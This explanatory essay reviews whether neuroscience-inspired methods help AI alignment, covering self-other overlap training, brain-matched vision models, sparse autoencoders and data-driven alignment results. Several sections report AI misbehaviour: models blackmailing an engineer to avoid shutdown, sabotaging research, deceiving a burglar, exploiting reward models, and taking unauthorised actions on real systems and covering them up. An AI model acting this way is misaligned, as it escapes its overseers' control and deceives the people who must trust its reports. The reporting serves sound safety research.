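Miller's own account of evolution is also discouraging. Evolution found working reward systems after a vast number of failures, and most species have died out. It also gave animals separate drives, such as hunger and fear, that often conflict, rather than a single formula. Miller concluded that alignment might be even harder than people realise. AI developers have an advantage over evolution because they can choose the traits they want, as dog breeders did, and test a system before releasing it, but this helps only if dangerous behaviour shows up in the tests.

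### What if advanced AI is not built like a brain?

Byrnes's programme is most useful if future AI learns much as the brain does. At the end of 2025 he guessed that language models would stop improving before they reached general intelligence by his definition, but acknowledged that they hadn't stopped yet. They have kept improving since. *My research agenda and work* argues that the first AI capable of taking over will more likely be a language model with added systems for continuous learning and for managing its own work.

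Byrnes replies that nobody knows which design will reach AGI first, and that far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AI. That is a good reason to do some work on brain-like AI as insurance, but a weaker reason to expect his methods to protect people from the systems that companies are building now.

In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith questions whether human-like motives are necessary. He argues that an AI's motives only have to produce safe behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. He concedes that this leaves some familiar problems, such as an AI that finds a harmful plan its principles don't quite forbid, or one that pretends to be aligned.

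### Training a model to treat itself and others alike

One method inspired by human empathy already works on ordinary language models, at least in small tests. In December 2024 Marc Carauleanu, Berg and colleagues at the company AE Studio published experiments on the method, called "self-other overlap". They drew on brain imaging, which shows that some of the same areas respond to a person's own pain and to other people's. In a 2018 study, people who had donated a kidney to a stranger showed more of this overlap than other people.

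The researchers wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts, one about the model itself and one about someone else. Training adjusted the model to reduce the difference between its internal activity in one layer on the two prompts. For instance, if two units had activities of 2 and 0 for "you" and 0 and 2 for "Bob", the average squared difference would be 4. If training changed them to 1.2 and 0.8 for "you" and 0.8 and 1.2 for "Bob", the difference would fall to 0.16. The training did not directly reward honest answers.

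In the main test, a burglar called Bob wants to steal an expensive object but doesn't know which of two rooms it is in. The model is told that it doesn't want to lose the object, and it has to tell Bob which room to go to. If it sends him to the room with the cheap object, the answer counts as deceptive. The table also gives scores on MT-Bench, which rates general conversational ability out of 10.

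| Model | Deceptive answers before | After | MT-Bench before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% | 9.0 | 8.5 |

Deception fell sharply, but the two larger models lost a little general ability. Deception also fell in other stories, including a treasure hunt, though not always as far. In a simulated game where an agent could mislead a rival by moving towards the wrong landmark, similar training made the agent less deceptive.

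It isn't clear that the models became more honest in general. If the training simply made a model confuse itself with Bob, it might name the room it would choose for itself, the one with the expensive object, which happens to be the honest answer. The researchers checked for this with a story in which Bob and the model know different things, and the trained models could still tell themselves apart from Bob. A more direct test would use a model that wanted the cheap object for itself, because a confused model would then give a false answer. The main test is also an odd measure of good behaviour, since many people would think it right to lie to a burglar.

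The effect might not last through further training either. The researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2023 that empathy arises naturally, because a brain that has learned what is good for itself will apply the same judgement to others. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. If Byrnes is right, a model that benefits from treating itself and others differently could relearn to do so unless the overlap training continued.

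The method needed very little neuroscience. Engineers have trained networks to respond alike to paired inputs since the early 1990s, when one group used the technique to check signatures. Brain imaging suggested which inputs to pair, but the ordinary advice to put oneself in another person's place might have suggested the same pairs. Researchers could test whether the self-other pairs matter by training the same models on pairs unrelated to empathy and seeing whether deception falls as much.

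## Does neuroscience make neural networks safer or easier to inspect?

Neuroscience has made image recognisers somewhat harder to fool, though ordinary robust training seems to work better. It has also supplied ideas for inspecting networks. There is little evidence so far that brain recordings make language models safer. Most of this work copies how the brain perceives things, trains networks on brain recordings, or borrows the methods used to study the brain, and unlike Byrnes's work, it does not deal with motives.

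Mineault and colleagues reviewed such proposals in their 2024 roadmap, considering eight routes to AI that copes with unexpected inputs, does what people mean rather than what they say, and can be checked.

| Route | What it needs |
|---|---|
| Model the senses well enough to copy their reliability | About 3 hours of recordings for a macaque's primary visual cortex, and 26 for a later visual area |
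| Simulate whole animals from their brain activity, bodies and behaviour | Recordings of natural behaviour (public archives held about 100,000 hours of brain data of all kinds) |
| Simulate a brain neuron by neuron | A map of every connection, at $20–59 trillion for a human brain with existing electron microscopy |
| Build explicit models of human reasoning | Human behaviour on a wide range of tasks, and a new programming language |
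| Fine-tune AI on brain data | Tens or hundreds of hours of recordings from each person |
| Train AI through stages like those of evolution | Simulated bodies and environments |
| Work out what the brain rewards | Recordings and maps of reward circuits |
| Inspect networks with neuroscientists' methods | Access to the network, and hardly any brain data |

Modelling the senses is among the more practical routes. Researchers train a network, called a digital twin, to predict how an animal's neurons will respond to any image. The table lists the estimated hours of recording a twin needs to predict 80% of the predictable variation in a neuron's responses. Pooling data from several animals reduces the recording needed from a new one. A twin trained on eight mice needed only 16 minutes of recordings from a new mouse to perform as well as a twin trained on 76 minutes from that mouse alone.

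A map of every connection in a brain, called a "connectome", is far more expensive to make, mainly because people have to correct the computer's tracing of each neuron. For a mouse, these corrections could take 300,000 to a million person-years. Mineault and colleagues hoped that labelling neurons with molecular barcodes would remove most of this work and bring the cost of a human connectome below $1 billion within ten years. Marblestone and Payne write in *Mapping the Brain for Alignment* that a connectome once projected to cost $1 billion could soon cost nearer $30 million. But most connectomes don't show how strong the connections are or how they change with learning, and a working simulation would need both.

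Mineault and colleagues acknowledged that neural recording was advancing much more slowly than AI computing power. The number of neurons that researchers can record at once with electrodes doubles about every five years, while the computing power used for AI was doubling every six to ten months. At those rates, researchers could record about four times as many neurons after ten years, while computing power would grow at least 4,000-fold. It is also hard to know what to look for. One of the group acknowledges in an essay for The Transmitter, *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, that many of the aspects of cognition most relevant to safety "are poorly characterized".

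Researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain in 2024. A wiring diagram of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex followed in 2025, with recordings from about 75,000 of its neurons. *NeuralBench* (2026) compares 14 network designs on 36 tasks that use electrical activity recorded through the scalp. Other projects were still proposals. Foresight Institute's *Ninon Lizé Masclef* describes a plan to measure the "cognitive distance" between AI and human imagination, and *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes training large models directly on brain data. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that treating brain data as general training material would encourage people to collect it well beyond medicine and research.

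### Making image recognisers harder to fool

Adding faint noise to a photograph of a chihuahua can make an image classifier label it a microwave with high confidence. People barely notice the change, so an obvious defence is to make the classifier process images more as people do.

These attacks combine many tiny changes. Suppose a simple recogniser measures the brightness of 10,000 pixels on a scale from 0 to 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and reports a dog if the total is above zero. One photograph scores 0.5. An attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens the others by the same amount. The total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, to −0.5, although each pixel has changed by only 1% of its range.

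In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues replaced the first stage of several image-recognition networks with a fixed simulation of the primary visual cortex. The simulation had edge detectors based on published monkey recordings, units modelled on simple and complex cells, and random noise like that of real neurons. The remaining layers learned from labelled photographs as usual. According to figures collected by Mineault and colleagues, the simulation raised a standard network's accuracy under a strong adversarial attack by 37 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered photographs fell by about four points.

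The noise accounted for much of the protection. When Dapello and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the simulation, the network became much easier to attack. Noise can also make a network look safer than it is by disrupting the attacker's calculations, so the researchers averaged over repeated runs when designing their attacks. They concluded that every part of the simulation contributed to the protection. But engineers already knew, without any model of the brain, that adding random noise to images can protect a network.

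Other groups used brain recordings to guide training. For each pair of images, they measured how similar the brain's two responses were and how similar the network's were, and penalised the difference. For example, if the similarity between a cat and a dog is 0.8 in a monkey's neurons and 0.5 in the network, and the similarity between a cat and a car is 0.1 in the neurons and 0.6 in the network, the penalty might be (0.8 − 0.5)² + (0.1 − 0.6)² = 0.34. Training reduces this penalty along with the usual classification errors.

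In 2019 Zhe Li and colleagues trained a network using the responses of about 8,000 neurons in mice. On small grey images with added noise, it was 22.5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network, and it also beat control networks that had not learned from the mouse data. Dapello and colleagues later used 188 neurons from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area important for recognising objects. Accuracy under attack rose by 20.9 points on images like those in the recordings and by 11.1 points on ordinary photographs. But these attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 0.1% or 0.2% of its range, which is less than one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels.

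Much of the benefit may come from relying less on fine detail in images, where attackers can hide their changes. In 2023 Li and colleagues reported that networks trained to match brain recordings relied more on coarse patterns and less on fine detail, as did networks made robust by other methods. Blurring the images first also gave some protection against both attacks and ordinary corruption. Engineers may therefore have been able to produce this useful effect by blurring images instead of using brain recordings.

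The usual defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answer for the altered images. Most studies of brain-matched networks compared them only with undefended ones. Mineault and colleagues ran a fairer comparison in a simulation, with an already robust network standing in for the brain. With the smallest training set, an ordinary network got 45% of attacked examples right, a network trained to match the stand-in's internal activity got 62%, and one given adversarial training got 68%. Combining the two methods added at most one more percentage point.

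Even a one-point gain could be worthwhile, since Mineault and colleagues estimated that getting it from adversarial training alone could take twice the computing power. But the simulation used perfect recordings of the stand-in. In a second simulation, adding noise to the recordings shrank the benefit and eventually removed it. Real brain recordings are noisy, and the group concluded that there was "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to robust networks. They still hoped that understanding how the brain achieves robustness would inspire new defences.

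Adversarial training has its own limits. In 2024 Brian Bartoldson and colleagues used it to reach about 74% accuracy on small photographs when attackers could change each pixel by about 3% of its range. This attack was much stronger than the one the monkey-matched networks faced, though the images were different. Training the best such networks took about as much computing power as training GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would classify only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, partly because some no longer looked like the original object.

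### Training on brain recordings and human judgements

In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) took three pretrained speech networks, including part of Whisper, and trained each to predict activity at tens of thousands of points in a listener's brain. They used fMRI recordings of eight people listening to 6.4 hours of stories. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen.

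For two of the three networks, the match with brain areas that process language improved by about 30% on a story kept out of training. All three did better on a range of speech tasks, including recognising words, but their ability to recognise emotion hardly changed. The recordings did supply useful information, because neither pairing the audio with the wrong stretches of brain activity nor training further on the audio alone brought the same benefit.

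Brains may not be the only source of that information. Moussa and colleagues also trained the speech networks to imitate the internal activity of text-based language models, which improved performance on the two tasks where brain recordings had helped most. In a follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models*, Moussa and Toneva (2025) combined recordings from three people who had each heard about 16 hours of stories. The new network needed only a fifth as much data from a new person to predict their brain activity as well as before, which is valuable for neuroscience. On the two speech tasks, however, it only caught up with a network trained to imitate Llama 2, a language model anyone can download. The tasks, identifying the phonemes in a recording and predicting the type of sentence, were also modest tests of understanding.

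*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) reports that training a language model to match brain activity less closely also made it worse at linguistic tasks, while training it to match more closely made it better at them. This shows that the match is connected to linguistic ability. But grammar and meaning help to predict brain activity, so a model that matches it less closely may simply have lost some information about grammar and meaning.

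None of these experiments tested whether a model behaved more safely. The closest attempt Mineault and colleagues mention was a study that fine-tuned language models on fMRI recordings of people making moral decisions. It found no benefit, perhaps because it had too little data. Brain recordings are also expensive, and people can usually just say what they think. Speech conveys about 39 bits of information a second, compared with about 7 for the best fMRI text decoding the group listed. The group therefore thought brain recordings would be most useful for things people can't easily report, such as intuitions about a social situation, or might not report honestly.

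Asking people simple questions has produced clearer gains. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) started from a large set of judgements in which people saw three pictures and picked the odd one out. Image networks often get broad categories wrong in such tests. One network placed lizards close to plants and fruit because the pictures had similar colours, textures or backgrounds.

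The group first adjusted a large image network until its choices resembled people's. Its choices matched theirs on 61.7% of new examples. The best possible score was about 67%, because people disagree with one another. The group then used this network to label a much larger number of image triplets and trained other networks on those labels. On triplets from broadly different categories, the retrained networks matched the most common human answer 66% to 69% of the time, up from 36% to 57% before retraining.

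Retraining the networks to match human judgements also helped with tasks they had not been trained for. When Muttenthaler and colleagues had the networks classify images after seeing one example of each category, the retrained versions did better in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. On a set of natural photographs that often mislead image classifiers, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points, comparable with methods designed for such images.

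The judgements work like labels, so using them requires no theory of vision. A network that groups lizards with other animals may also make fewer strange mistakes, which matters if it is used in a car or a hospital. But the training would not make a system less likely to deceive people, because it concerns how the system represents the world rather than its goals.

### Should a network resemble a brain?

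Around 2014, networks that recognised objects more accurately also predicted the activity of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex better, as one might expect if resembling the brain made networks better. But in 2023 Drew Linsley and colleagues reported that this trend had reversed. As networks became more accurate on ImageNet, they had become worse at predicting those neurons, and they relied on different parts of the image.

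Brain-Score is a public set of tests of how well models predict brain activity. Mineault and colleagues found that its scores on nine visual datasets had barely moved in six years. This may be partly because recordings are noisy and quite different models can do equally well. For example, a model trained to translate German predicted brain activity in people who spoke only English as well as one trained to predict the next word. A higher score is therefore weak evidence of which of a network's properties make it brain-like.

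The link with robustness has held up better, since adversarially trained networks tend to match the brain more closely than ordinary ones. This fits the idea that the brain and adversarially trained networks both rely less on fragile details than ordinary networks do. Engineers can therefore make a network more brain-like without using any brain data.

Cheung (2026), in *Beneficial Misalignment*, objects to the goal of making AI resemble the brain. He argues that resemblance may be a useful sign of competence while machines are worse than people, but becomes a limit once they are better. For example, AlphaGo estimated a 1-in-10,000 chance that a human player would choose the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, and that move helped it win. Cheung would judge AI by whether it achieves goals people care about, and keep the brain as a target only for research that aims to explain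 the brain.

This argument is persuasive about ability, but less so about safety. People can see that a strange move in Go worked without understanding it, but if a system proposes an equally strange plan for running a power grid, they may want to understand the plan before trying it. A more human-like system might be easier to understand, though human-like vision doesn't guarantee that.

### From sparse coding to sparse autoencoders

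Researchers who inspect neural networks often find that a single unit responds to several unrelated things, a problem familiar to neuroscientists. According to Mineault and colleagues, estimates of the share of units in language models with one clear meaning range from zero to 35%. Networks seem to represent more concepts than they have units by giving each concept its own combination of units.

Suppose a network has two units and represents three concepts as pairs of activity levels: dogs as (1, 0), legal language as (−0.5, 0.87) and rhyme as (−0.5, −0.87). A strongly legal passage might produce (−1, 1.74), which is legal language at strength 2. The first unit alone isn't enough to tell legal language from rhyme, since both make it negative. Even the two units together allow more than one explanation, because dogs at strength 1, legal language at 3 and rhyme at 1 also add up to (−1, 1.74).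 But if only a few concepts are usually present at once, legal language alone is the more likely explanation.

Neuroscientists had used the same principle to explain vision. Horace Barlow argued in the 1960s and 1970s that the brain represents a scene with as few active neurons as it can. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field turned this into an algorithm called sparse coding. It learned a set of small patterns that could be added together to reproduce patches of natural photographs, using only a few for each patch. The patterns looked like short edges at particular angles and positions, much like the edges that Hubel and Wiesel had found simple cells respond to.

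A sparse autoencoder applies this to a network's internal activity. It is a small extra network that turns the activity x into a long list of feature strengths f, none of them negative, and then uses them to produce a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ × (f1 + f2 + f3 + …)

The first part penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises using more or stronger features than necessary, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. With λ = 0.1, the two explanations of the legal text receive penalties of 0.2 and 0.5, so training favours the one with a single concept.

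Neuroscience deserves credit, since interpretability researchers knew and cited Olshausen and Field's work. But signal-processing engineers developed very similar methods in the early 1990s to describe sounds and images compactly, and someone trying to interpret a language model could have started from those instead.

The method spread quickly. Anthropic used it in 2023 to find thousands of understandable features in a tiny language model, and a year later found millions in Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing conversations back to the bridge. Mineault and colleagues suggest using this kind of steering to suppress flattery or dangerous advice.

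Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders had cooled by 2025. That March, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to detect harmful requests from a model's internal activity. A simple classifier trained on labelled examples did better than one built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on kinds of request missing from the training data. The team made sparse autoencoders a lower priority, although Google released a large new collection of them in December. The classifier had an advantage because researchers already knew what they were looking for and could label it, whereas sparse autoencoders are more useful for finding things nobody has thought to look for. In September 2025, Anthropic used them to find features in Claude Sonnet 4.5 related to recognising when it is being tested, and suppressing some of these features made the model misbehave somewhat more often.

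### Could these methods explain a microprocessor?

Researchers can find a feature that looks meaningful without understanding the system, and with a brain they have no known right answer to check it against. So in 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience methods on a system people had designed, the 6502 microprocessor from the 1970s, which has about 3,500 transistors. They simulated it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

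Jonas and Kording removed a processor's transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing certain transistors stopped just one of the games it ran. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation that the game happens to need, such as part of an addition, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The activity of some transistors also varied with the brightness of the screen, though they had no direct role in controlling it. A method related to sparse coding picked out real signals, including the processor's clock, but Jonas and Kording recognised them only because they already knew the design.

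They had complete, noise-free recordings of every transistor, so more data would not have helped. This is a serious problem for the parts of the roadmap that depend mainly on larger recordings. It applies less directly to AI networks, where researchers can test an explanation by changing the network or rebuilding part of it. In one case described by Mineault and colleagues, researchers used tuning curves, a standard tool of visual neuroscience, to identify units that detect curves in images. The researchers then set the connections of a replacement circuit by hand, and it behaved much like the original.

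Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results in tests where researchers knew the right answer. In early 2026, Anton Korznikov and colleagues tested them on artificial data built from known features. The autoencoders reproduced 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. On real language models, versions with partly random features scored almost as well as ordinary ones on common measures of interpretability.

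A more practical test went better. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to have a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the reward models used to train it. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. The three teams with access to its internal activity and training data found the objective using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not find the objective.

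## Does the engineering record carry over to alignment?

The engineering record carries over fairly well to alignment failures that researchers can already measure, but it is a poor guide to the rest. The argument from the record against brain-inspired alignment runs roughly like this:

1. In speech and language technology, systems built on detailed models of people lost to systems that learned from data.
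2. Alignment is a similar problem.
3. So alignment methods built on detailed models of people will probably lose too.

The 2023 essay *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* similarly argues that "basically all deep learning progress has been empirical", often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicts that researchers will align deep learning systems in much the same way. The essay criticizes mathematical theory rather than brain science, but the reasoning would apply to both.

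The first premise is true of rules that experts fixed in advance, much less true of adjustable structure such as convolution, and false of human labels. The second premise is harder to assess, because alignment could resemble speech recognition in many ways that don't matter. The conclusion follows only if alignment shares the conditions that let learning from data win.

### Must alignment rest on an understanding of minds?

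People argued about this on a web forum in 2026, after Anthropic published a constitution describing the character and values it wants its AI model, Claude, to have. The blogger Zack Davis criticised the constitution in *Terrified Comments on Corrigibility in Claude's Constitution* (2026). Corrigibility is an AI's willingness to let people change its goals. Davis wrote in a prologue that a believable alignment programme would be based on a deep mechanistic understanding of both intelligence and human values, with engineers who knew what every part of the brain does and could write code to do the same work.

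One commenter replied that this hope repeats an old mistake. Early AI researchers wrote rules for manipulating symbols, which worked for algebra but not for fetching milk from a fridge. Even perfect problem-solving rules would be useless to a robot that couldn't turn its camera image into the right symbols. The commenter attributed this failure to the complexity of the world rather than to the engineers. A mind mostly has to know countless particular facts and habits, so any system that copes with them will be huge and messy, and only its learning process can be described briefly. The commenter concluded that a complete science of the brain would reveal what each region learns to predict and where it sends its output, which wouldn't help much with alignment.

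Another reader answered that this made the situation look worse, because if nobody can understand such a system well enough to trust it, people have little reason to feel safe once it is smarter than they are. The same reader noted that researchers sometimes find tidy mathematical structure inside messy networks, for instance in how a network represents the days of the week. A third reader pointed out that even a program as large as Microsoft Word relies on a few reusable ideas, and a programmer who understands those can change the program without memorising the rest.

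The commenter dictated the comment into a phone without checking sources, and some of the neuroscience was speculative. But the main point fits the history of speech recognition, where nobody wrote down what a successful network had learned. It applies less clearly to motives, because Byrnes is betting that the innate circuits behind them are much simpler than what the cortex learns.

The dispute predates the constitution. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023) complained that most AI researchers had given up trying to develop a theory of cognition. A commenter on the essay found it odd to call the field less scientific now that it had working machine intelligence to study.

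*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work, towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Lewis Smith and colleagues. Both teams can inspect and alter every connection in the networks they study, which no neuroscientist can do with a living human brain. If they found full understanding too distant a goal, a full understanding of the brain is probably even further away.

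But Lindsey also thinks partial understanding has become more urgent. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, and newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

### Where the comparison holds

Some alignment failures now have tests that work much like word error rate. Researchers can give a model a fixed set of questions and count how often it lies, flatters the user or helps with a harmful request. If the record from speech recognition carries over to any part of alignment, it should carry over to these failures.

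*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 could reduce ten kinds of alignment failure. Each agent worked on one kind. It searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, checked the scores and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used for tuning, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

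Chen and colleagues gave 28 experienced researchers up to eight hours to devise methods for the same tests, and the agents' best methods beat theirs. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve the results. This looks a lot like the bitter lesson. Eight hours is short for research, though, and the researchers might have done better with months.

The agents also had an unusually clear target. Chen and colleagues contrast these failures with tasks that have no comparable test, such as finding out what a model knows but doesn't report. Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) calls measuring the success of alignment research "enormously challenging", even though researchers can count many common failures.

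### Where it breaks down

In speech recognition, two competent typists will usually produce nearly the same transcript. People may disagree completely, however competent they are, about whether an AI should help a patient hide a diagnosis from their family. More labels would show how many people take each side, but not which answer the AI should give.

Judges can also be fooled. A speech recogniser was scored against a transcript that already existed, so it couldn't improve its score by fooling the typist. Suppose a coding assistant can either try to fix a bug, which works 70% of the time, or hide the error message, which fools the reviewer 80% of the time. Training on the reviewer's approval favours hiding the message, and more reviews by the same person would reinforce this behaviour. Whether this happens in practice depends on how hard the task is to do, fake and check, so it will be a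 serious problem only for some tasks.

Davis imagines that morality consists of 100 yes-or-no questions, and that each person has a 90% chance of getting each one right, independently of everyone else. Only about one person in 38,000 would get them all right, but a majority vote among 25 people almost certainly would. A model trained on everybody's writing might therefore have better moral judgement than nearly any individual. But voting doesn't remove mistakes that most people share. People in some past societies burned cats for fun, as another participant in the discussion pointed out, and polling them would not have corrected that.

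These problems make knowledge of people more important for defining the target in alignment than it was in speech recognition. Human perception defined success in speech recognition, but a typist could transcribe a recording correctly without any theory of hearing. An annotator comparing two answers may be tired, biased or deceived, and researchers can't distinguish what people value from their mistakes by behaviour alone. Psychologists could help researchers decide whom to ask, how to word the question and when to distrust the reply, even if the AI doesn't work like a brain.

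Failures in speech recognition also did little harm. A wrong word annoyed a user, and engineers could add the recording to the training data. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, is concerned with what he calls "dangerous inputs", situations in which an AI could succeed in escaping control. Developers can't safely collect thousands of examples of these and correct the errors afterwards, so they have to train on safe situations and hope that good behaviour carries over.

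*Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this with teaching a network to recognise forks. Most tests resemble showing the network a new fork of a familiar design. A two-pronged wooden fork seen from below through a glass table is much further from the training data, and the essay likens this to training a chatbot and then relying on it to run the world. Speech recognisers trained on careful reading had the same problem with ordinary conversation, but engineers could record conversations to train on.

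There is also a reason to expect ability to carry over to new situations better than good values. A capable system can often notice that a plan isn't working and fix it, so very different tasks all push it towards competence. But if it has learned a slightly wrong goal, its plans may work perfectly and give it no reason to change the goal.

Even rare failures matter when so many people use AI. A recogniser that got one word in a thousand wrong would be superb, but the same failure rate could be serious in a chatbot. In an interview introduced by Zershaaneh Qureshi, the alignment researcher Owain Evans considers a chatbot with a billion monthly users and a 1-in-1,000 chance of seriously bad behaviour. If that is the chance for each user, the behaviour would affect a million people a month. Evans's team also found that fairly small changes to the training data could give a model a broadly nasty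 personality. One such model added Hitler's cabinet to the guest list for a dinner party of historical figures.

These differences weaken the argument against brain-inspired alignment, but they don't amount to an argument for it. If researchers can't properly measure success in alignment, they also can't easily tell when a theory of human sympathy is wrong. ARPA's speech researchers, by contrast, were able to find out which of their hand-built systems misunderstood people.

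### How well is the data-driven approach doing?

The data-driven approach has improved quickly on some tests. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fix a failure that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models and that other companies' models shared. In fictional workplace dilemmas, the models sometimes sabotaged research, framed people for crimes or blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

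The group concluded that gaps in safety training were mainly responsible. Nearly all of that training was ordinary chats, whereas in these tests the model acted on its own with software tools. The group thinks that in unfamiliar settings a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

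Kutasov and colleagues then gave Sonnet 4 extra training on several kinds of text. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards, averaged over three dilemmas. A token is a word or part of a word.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, and the AI discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
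| More examples of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The last row is the most surprising because the user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice. This training matched the best result from direct practice with about a 28th as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Training on Claude's earlier answers left the rate at 19%, before Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution more closely.

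In other experiments, the group trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large, carefully built set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

This approach uses a lot of human knowledge, but mostly as text that a model learns from. For the part that draws on psychology, Kutasov and colleagues wrote roughly 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries and handling self-criticism. Adding these stories cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. They acknowledge that any stories about a kind and ethical AI might have worked equally well. Many claims for brain-inspired methods also lack a control that would rule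 out this kind of explanation.

They also list more general limits. Their tests cover only some of the ways a model could misbehave, and they experimented mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They don't fully understand why their methods work, and they don't think the methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

The results also show that a good test score can mislead. Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero after Anthropic trained it directly on dilemmas like those in the test. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the newer methods.

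Later events were less encouraging. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses several incidents from that summer in which Claude models took unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off some safeguards, and in three cases a configuration error had given the models internet access. Anthropic blamed poor operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. One of the models was Claude Mythos 5. Kutasov and colleagues write that Anthropic had used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5 had presumably received this training.

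In December, Lindsey wrote that the unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AI systems had included attempts to cover up disallowed actions and attacks on real people and computer systems. Lindsey also wrote that developers increasingly need interpretability to anticipate how training will shape a model's alignment. *Teaching Claude Why* found that some training carried over much better than other training. These failures are consistent with that finding, but they are a reason not to expect the successes it reported to extend to every situation. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had written in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models seemed "pretty well aligned", but that future ones were still very worrying.

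So the data-driven approach has not won in alignment as it did in speech. But it is far ahead in practice, because companies already use it on their main products, while the most detailed brain-based proposal still lacks a reward function that anyone could run.

### Is brain research too slow?

Even a correct theory of human social drives would be of little use if it arrived after the systems it was meant to make safe. Neuroscientists' recording methods have improved far more slowly than AI, and nobody has yet found the circuits that Byrnes describes.

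AI now speeds up some research tasks, including some in neuroscience. It might also take over correcting the computer's tracing of neurons, which accounts for much of the cost of a brain map. Experiments on living animals are harder to speed up. Suppose a research programme needs 20 years of analysis and 10 years of such experiments, one after the other. If AI makes the analysis ten times faster, the programme still takes 12 years instead of 30.

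AI also speeds up research on training methods, probably more than it speeds up brain research. The agents that Chen and colleagues tested could try a new training method in about half an hour, and no experiment on a rat's social behaviour is that quick. If both kinds of research speed up, brain research may fall further behind.

The results would also be hard to check. Chen and colleagues cite the argument that automated researchers can be dangerous where people can't easily judge their work, because mistakes will go unnoticed. A theory of why people care about one another would be much harder to check than a score on a test for flattery. People would also have to trust the AI that produced the theory before they had the theory meant to make AI trustworthy.

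Slow research can still be worth some money as insurance, since current methods might stop working on more capable systems, or progress in AI might stall. The slowness of brain research is therefore a better reason to keep it a small part of alignment work than to abandon it.

### Could it make AI more capable instead?

Research on cats' vision helped people build more powerful AI systems, and an insight into the brain that helps with safety might do the same. *Goal understand intelligence* suggests that designers who understood a system very well could force what it learns into forms that make the system easier to align. The same understanding would presumably help them make it smarter.

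Byrnes replies that the order in which researchers understand parts of the brain matters. He argues that if they understand the cortex's learning algorithm before the circuits behind human motives, they will know how to build a capable AI but not how to make it care about anyone. He therefore studies those circuits, and hopes his work adds little to an AI's general ability.

Work on safety and work on capabilities overlap, because better rewards also make better products. Training on human preferences was partly a safety technique, and it also helped turn language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. But some safety methods, such as self-other overlap training, don't seem to make models more capable.

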